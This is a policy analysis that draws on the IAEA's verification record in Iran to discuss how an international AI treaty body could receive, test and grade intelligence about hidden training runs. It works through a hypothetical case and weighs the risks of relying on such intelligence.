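### The non-compliance finding and the Israeli attack

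On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several locations. It also found that the Agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. France, Germany, the UK and the United States sponsored the resolution. The Board did not yet report Iran to the Security Council, which would have required a second resolution, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*.

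Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day and continued until 24 June. The United States attacked three sites on 22 June. Iran had already complained that the Agency's assessment "merely serves as a pretext" for political campaigns against it, according to Iran Daily's *Iran says IAEA report based on 'fabricated' docs provided by Israel* (2025).

The dates alone do not show that the Board's vote caused the attack. Israel could not have planned a 12-day air campaign overnight, so it must have prepared it before the vote. The resolution may have affected when Israel struck or how much criticism it expected, but that is speculation. The assessment was also a poor argument for urgent military action, because the programme it described had ended two decades earlier. A separate Agency report of the same date covered a more immediate danger, Iran's stockpile of 408.6 kilograms of uranium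 enriched to 60 per cent. That uranium would need little further enrichment to reach the 90 per cent used in weapons.

The attack did directly interrupt one inspection. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors had planned to visit it on the 13th. In November 2026 they still had not seen it, and the Agency did not know exactly where it was.

### Inspections since the attacks

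The Agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo that September on steps for restarting inspections. Grossi told the Board in an IAEA statement (2025) that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November. On 20 November the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium stockpile, and that same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. In the view of Western governments, the Security Council's old resolutions on Iran were back in force by then, including the one from 2010 that demanded prompt access to any site, but Iran regards them as expired.

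The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of American-Iranian talks that Grossi had attended. The IAEA said satellite images showed damage to entrance buildings at the Natanz enrichment plant and severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab. The images also showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's working nuclear power station. In July Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna (2026) reported an American attack on another nuclear power plant, at Darkhovin.

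The Board's resolution of 10 June 2026 demanded access but did not refer Iran to the Security Council. The Board made the referral on 9 September by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) described Council action as unlikely because Russia and China can veto it. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said later that month that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

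Grossi told the Board in November that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Nobody outside Iran could verify what had happened to its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which the Agency put at 440.9 kilograms when the bombing began in June 2025. Grossi has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs. The four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from visiting the bombed sites. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, had told the Board in September that safe access was "materially impossible". In November he said that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

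Iran could reasonably worry that inspectors' findings might help someone choose targets, while the Agency could not account for material it should normally check every month. The older investigation had meanwhile stopped. In June 2026 the Agency reported that Iran had not engaged on the questions raised in the May 2025 assessment, including those about the undeclared locations.

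## An AI verification body that depends on national intelligence

In December 2026 no international body could verify a limit on AI, though governments had begun to set up AI institutions. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) reported that 29 countries had signed a treaty that July to create an intergovernmental AI body. In September the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Such a channel lets the two governments warn or question each other, but it does not entitle anyone to inspect a data centre.

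The tools for checking are unfinished too. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from an Oxford research group, judged that nobody could yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort could change that. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) still described the available methods as varying in maturity and needing more research and testing.

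An AI verification body founded now would therefore be in much the same position as the IAEA was with Iran's suspected weapons work. It could ask questions, but it would depend largely on governments choosing to share evidence of hidden projects.

### What the proposals say about intelligence

The nuclear record suggests that an AI verification body should accept intelligence from states. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, looked at the four countries where the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the Agency began to look mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it was using exceptional powers from the Security Council. Baker found no case in which the Agency's ordinary procedures had provided the first evidence. This slightly understates the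 inspectors' role, because their own samples in North Korea had shown that plutonium was missing before American images showed them where to look. The count also cannot include facilities that nobody has found.

News media had reported on Natanz six months before ElBaradei first got there, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits the Agency's monitoring system with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment plants. The mistake matters for anyone designing an AI body, because if cameras and sampling had found Iran's hidden plants, good instruments in declared data centres might be enough.

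*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, treats national intelligence as one of six layers of verification. Three layers are technical: security features in AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Cheats could probably get around the technical layers until research advances considerably. The other three need little preparation, so intelligence is one of the few layers that governments could use soon. The paper also lists the drawbacks of intelligence: it is more adversarial, nobody knows how well it would work, and third parties find it harder to verify.

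Harack and colleagues write that intelligence can reveal that a declaration is false or incomplete, for instance because a country has left out a site. But they doubt that spying or hacking could give a government reliable, continuing access to the details of everything a rival's data centres compute. So a spy agency is more likely to learn that a hidden data centre exists than to establish exactly what its owners did there.

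The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what they estimate DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 AI chips in a monitored facility.

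Scher and colleagues propose a technical body that would do roughly the job of the Agency's Secretariat and that "relies primarily on parties to provide key intelligence". They decided against giving it its own spy service, which would be unprecedented, and they think governments already have strong reasons to watch for superintelligence. They cite the Agency's use of intelligence on Iran and North Korea as a precedent. Their proposal also includes protection and asylum for whistleblowers, which nuclear safeguards lack.

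Two of the draft's provisions would conflict in a case like Iran's. Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing the intelligence services' "third party rule", under which nobody passes information on without the consent of the government that supplied it. Yet the draft also requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, and says that it "does not filter or withhold information" from them. If a government reported a hidden Chinese project, the body would therefore have to give the report to China.

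The other provision requires the consensus of an Executive Council for inspections of suspected sites. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. North Korea had no such veto in 1993, so the IAEA's Board did not need its agreement to call on it to admit inspectors.

### The American accusations of September 2026

A recent dispute suggests what governments might bring to an AI verification body. On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on a better model's answers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They said the companies had extracted billions of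 tokens, the small units of text that models process, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They also said that the companies used proxies to avoid detection and shared bulk-bought subscriptions to save money, and that the Chinese government was "likely" aware.

China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless but defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Iran had made a similar argument about detonators, that a technology with suspicious uses also had ordinary ones. Beijing had made a counter-accusation in July, according to AFP's *Beijing Accuses US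 AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

A neutral investigator could test some of the American claims. The companies whose models were allegedly copied should have records of accounts, payments and requests, and could show them to an outsider. The claim about what Chinese officials knew would be much harder to test. The evidence would probably come from intercepted messages or informants, which intelligence services are least willing to show, and the agencies' summary gives their judgement without the evidence. The agencies did qualify this claim with "likely", which marks it as less certain than the others.

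The number of accusers is also a poor guide to the number of independent sources. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported a similar White House accusation in April, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had already blamed DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. If the agencies relied on the two companies' records, the later accusations may add detail but no independent source. The agencies accused the Chinese firms of breaking American companies' terms of use, not an international rule. But if an AI treaty had covered the matter, its verification staff would have faced the same questions.

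### Physical evidence and copied records

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) relates each of the IAEA's tools to AI. Environmental sampling, which helped most in Iran after 2018, is the hardest to transfer. Uranium particles remained at Turquzabad after Iran cleared the site, but Baker found no obvious equivalent for AI. When a training run ends, the heat disperses and the owner can use the chips for other work.

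However, a large run is hard to hide completely while it is under way, because it needs thousands of specialised chips, a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes how outsiders might look for these with satellite and thermal images, customs data, and records of power use that a government could obtain by spying on the grid. Baker adds that far fewer companies make advanced chips than handle uranium and nuclear equipment. Purchase records should therefore be more informative about a hidden AI project than they were about Iran, whose suspicious purchases included cameras and radiation detectors with many civilian uses.

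But the same chips can lawfully run models that already exist. Scher and colleagues point out that, with the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspecting the cables could therefore help, although fast connections would show only that the owner was able to train a model there.

Records of the work are much easier to fake. Training logs, internal messages and reports are digital files, and someone who knows the field could write convincing ones. A copy is identical to the original and has no ink, paper or seal to examine. Iran argued in 2008 that anyone could have manipulated the electronic files in the alleged studies, and an accused AI developer could say the same about nearly all the evidence against it.

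A stolen model would be harder to fake, because the forger would need a model that worked, but it would not show how much computing had gone into it. If the American agencies are right about distillation, a developer can train a capable model faster and more cheaply by using the outputs of a better one. Investigators who found a strong model could not safely infer that its owner had done a huge training run, or even that the owner had trained it.

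Inspectors could make some digital evidence difficult to forge if they had equipment in place beforehand. Harack and colleagues describe "cryptographic commitments", which are short strings computed from a file. The file's owner can later use them to prove that it has not changed, without revealing its contents until then. If trusted hardware produced these strings throughout a training run, the developer could not change the record afterwards without being detected. Baker and colleagues discuss re-running parts of a declared job to see whether the results match, though researchers still need ways to detect code and data designed to fool that test.

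Both methods work only where inspectors already have access. They would make audits of declared data centres much more reliable, but for a hidden data centre the body would still have mostly outside observations and copied files. Limits on research would be even harder to verify. Scher and colleagues propose banning some work on better algorithms, but acknowledge that a few researchers could pursue alternative approaches on ordinary hardware. Evidence of such research would consist almost entirely of documents and testimony, as it did for Iran's computer modelling.

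### A hypothetical case: receiving the evidence

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁴ operations, as Scher and colleagues' draft does. Governments A and B tell the AI body that a company in country C has secretly exceeded the limit. They offer a copied internal report of a 20-day training run, purchase records for 4,000 chips, and satellite images of a building with new cooling equipment. C says the building is a weather forecasting centre. The draft sets deadlines and grants inspection rights for such a case. The rules below for handling the evidence are mainly inferences from what went right or wrong in the Iran case.

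When the verification body receives a file, its staff should record who supplied it, whether it is an original, and whether anyone has translated it, retyped it or removed markings. As of 2009, the IAEA seems not to have asked its suppliers whether the letters in the alleged studies had once carried security marks. The staff could also compute a cryptographic commitment for each file and send it to every member government. The body could then prove later that it had not altered the files, though not that they were genuine when it received them.

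States that supply intelligence will dislike these questions because the answers could expose a source. A state might reply vaguely, or withhold the report and send a summary that nobody can check.

The body should then agree in writing, before it accepts the files, whether it may keep copies, send the files to an outside laboratory, show them to C and describe them to the treaty's council, and when any restrictions will end. In 2007 the Agency promised Iran access to the alleged studies, but ElBaradei later had to admit that he was not authorised to hand over copies.

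Suppose A lets the body show C the images, and B lets it show the purchase records, but A refuses to release the internal report because only a dozen employees received it. A reasonable rule would let the staff use the report to decide where to look and what to ask, but not as the basis for a public finding of breach. Under this rule, the Agency would have needed other evidence that it could show before basing a finding on the link between green salt and the missile project, because that link depended on documents it had seen but did not hold.

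This rule has serious drawbacks. The staff might become convinced that C had broken the treaty but be unable to say so. A might also see little point in risking a source for a report that could never support a finding. But without the rule, C would have to defend itself against a document it could not examine, as Iran did.

Next, the staff should ask each supplier privately where its information came from. In this case, A got the internal report from an employee and passed it to B. B's customs service found the purchase records, and A's satellites took the images. Two governments therefore claim that a training run took place, but the claim has only one origin. The annex's reference to "more than ten Member States" obscured the same problem, because most of the annex's individual claims came from one or two states.

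Publishing the number of origins would help other governments weigh each claim, though a count of one would also help C find the leak. The count may also be wrong, because intelligence services do not always know where a partner's information came from.

### Checking the claim and questioning the accused

Some checks need no access to the site. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a plausible round figure for an H100. In one day, 4,000 chips would perform:

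4,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 1.4 × 10²³ operations

They would pass the limit after about a week and reach 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations in 20 days. If the internal report gives a total close to this, its figures are consistent. That would rule out a careless forgery, but a competent forger can do the same multiplication. A mismatch would not prove forgery, because real documents also contain mistakes. Either a scientist or a forger could have mislabelled the axis on the leaked Iranian graph.

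The body should also look for evidence that did not come from A or B. The samples from Turquzabad strengthened the case against Iran because the Agency's own inspectors had collected them. The body could buy its own satellite images, ask the chips' manufacturer who bought them, and request customs records from countries along the route. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, the building would draw about 6 megawatts, which might show up in thermal images or grid records. But gathering such evidence takes time, and with each enquiry, more people learn what the body suspects. A dealer who sold the chips through a front company might warn the customer.

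None of these checks would show what the company computed. This is less of an obstacle under the draft treaty, because keeping 4,000 such chips outside a monitored facility would already be a breach, and inspectors could establish that by counting the chips. Undeclared uranium played a similar role in Iran, which had to explain the material whatever its purpose. The Iranian case therefore suggests that an AI treaty should attach duties to things inspectors can count, and treat the size of a training run as a separate and harder question.

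Deciding when to first question C is difficult. The Agency asked to visit Parchin in January 2012 and did not see the suspect building until September 2015, by which time Iran had rebuilt much of the site. But Iran says the Agency never asked it about the explosive neutron sources before describing them in its May 2025 assessment. An accused country should have a chance to answer before publication, but asking also gives it time to remove evidence, and a company can delete logs in minutes.

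Scher and colleagues' draft offers two ways to proceed. One government can send another a formal concern, which the recipient must acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days. Or the Executive Council can call a challenge inspection, and the inspected country must grant access within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. Both countries involved must have approved the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

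Inspectors should visit a suspected data centre before they question the company. In 24 hours the company could wipe its disks, but it would struggle to get thousands of chips past the observers. The inspectors could record the chips' serial numbers, examine the connections between them, and then ask about the training run. The draft also prohibits deliberate concealment that hinders monitoring by satellite and similar means, a provision based on arms control treaties. Under this rule, putting a cover over a building, as Iran apparently did at Parchin, might itself be a breach.

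Inspectors should ask for facts that they can check without disclosing the source. Iran's explanation for its detonators became less credible because the first accidents it listed did not fit the dates of the programme. Baker gives an example from Syria, which told the Agency that some material was for hospital radiation therapy rooms. According to the shipping documents, it was for filtering acid. If C insists that the chips were for weather forecasting, inspectors can ask to see the forecasts, the contract and the people who used them.

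Interviews would also help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends holding them in neutral places, with guarantees of privacy and safety, and estimates that governments could arrange this in less than a year. Iran did not let the Agency interview key personnel. In C, interviews would put the staff at risk. If inspectors asked to see only the dozen employees who had received the report, they would show C where to look for the leak. To avoid this, they would have to interview many other people as well.

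C might refuse to admit any inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could presume that an uncooperative country is guilty, or could define the refusal as a breach of procedure. Defining it as a breach is safer, because the body could then report the refusal without guessing the reason for it. Outsiders had to guess why Iran refused inspectors access to Parchin.

### The finding and its later correction

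Suppose C admits the inspectors. They count 3,900 chips with fast connections between them, find that someone has wiped the disks, and see no sign of weather forecasts. The body could then report on each claim separately.

| Claim | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The company kept a large undeclared cluster | Inspectors' count; serial numbers that match the manufacturer's records | Established |
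| It used the cluster to train a model | Fast connections; wiped disks; no evidence of the declared use | Likely |
| The training run exceeded the limit | Internal report from one origin, which C has not seen | Possible, but no finding of breach |
| C's government knew | None | Not established |

The body should publish what it means by each word it uses to express confidence, for instance that "likely" means a probability of 70 to 90 per cent. The IAEA's single verdict in 2011, "overall, credible", was easy to apply to claims it did not fit.

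Separate grades would make such errors easier to spot, but they would disappoint the suppliers. A and B alleged an illegal training run, while the strongest finding is that a company failed to declare some chips. C would quote the last two rows of the table and ignore the first. The council would have a clear reason to impose sanctions only for the undeclared cluster.

The body also needs a way to revise its grades. Suppose that two years later an engineer leaves C and tells the body that the run crashed on the fifth day. At the rate calculated earlier, the run would have used about 7 × 10²³ operations, which is under the limit. The engineer may be telling the truth or protecting former colleagues, so the staff should check this story as they checked the first one. If they believe it, they should publish the old grade, the new grade and the reason for the change, but the finding about the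 undeclared chips would stay the same.

The Agency did not openly correct itself or explain the change when it began describing the site of the Marivan experiment as a "location" rather than a region of the same name, or when it decided that one sign of work on neutron sources was weaker than it had thought. An open correction would have helped Iran attack the rest of the annex, and a state that had supplied evidence might have resented seeing it downgraded in public. But critics noticed the changes anyway, and Kelley used the Agency's silence against it.

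An AI verification body should remain obliged to correct its findings after governments settle a dispute. The IAEA's Board closed its file on Iran in 2015 as part of a political bargain, but by 2024 the Agency had reversed its judgement that the amount of uranium missing from a laboratory was within measurement uncertainty.

### Whether to rely on intelligence at all

Even good rules for handling intelligence would not stop governments from choosing what to hand over. A state with good intelligence can report its rivals and keep quiet about its friends. The United States and China would have some of the best intelligence as well as the leading AI developers, and under Scher and colleagues' draft they would also control the council. A small country with a hidden cluster would be much more likely to be inspected than an American or Chinese company. Scher and colleagues defend the two countries'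 special position as a reflection of their actual power. No treaty would achieve much without them, which is a good reason to accept the arrangement even though it is not impartial.

A false tip could also have a commercial motive, since it might bring inspectors into a competitor's data centre, close to models worth billions of dollars. The quarrel over distillation shows that each government is already quick to suspect the other country's developers of copying. The draft would let the accused country reject particular inspectors and would limit what they could report, but C would still have to trust them not to look into anything else.

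The most serious objection is that intelligence can provide a pretext for force. The draft would let the council call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", and Scher and colleagues' overview of the agreement includes disrupting superintelligence development if needed. A forged report could then do far more damage than an unnecessary inspection. Exposing the forgery might not help. ElBaradei told the Security Council that the Niger papers were not authentic, and the invasion of Iraq began 13 days later. When a verification tool can also be used for enforcement, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. It would be sensible to extend this requirement to decisions based on intelligence, though it could not restrain a government willing to act outside the treaty.

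Fear of attack also makes inspections harder. Harack and colleagues recall that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he thought they might reveal details of his security apparatus that foreign powers could use against his regime. Iran has had similar worries since the 2025 bombing. A country that knows the body receives intelligence from its enemies will suspect that the body also gives them information. Under the draft, that suspicion would be partly right, because the body must share its inspection results with the United States and China.

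A body that refused all intelligence would avoid many of these suspicions, but it would probably miss most hidden work, because inspectors would need someone to tell them which buildings to examine. A building that draws 6 megawatts does not stand out much among ordinary data centres. Harack and colleagues also assume that developers will be able to spread training over several sites with little loss of efficiency, so each site could be smaller still.

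Governments would also keep spying on each other's AI projects whether or not the body accepted their intelligence. If it refused, they would act on their own conclusions, and no outside expert would have a chance to find the mistakes. The IAEA could not prevent the war in Iraq, but because the United States had given it the Niger papers, other governments learned before the invasion that the papers were fake.

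On balance, the body should accept intelligence but depend on it as little as possible. Protected whistleblowers could bring it information without going through an intelligence service. Baker recommends that governments start early with a limited verification system and expand it later, since the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. He also sketches a register that would track advanced chips from the factory onwards. With such a register, the staff might notice that 4,000 chips had disappeared. A tip from A or B would then help answer a question the body had already asked, as the satellite images did in North Korea.
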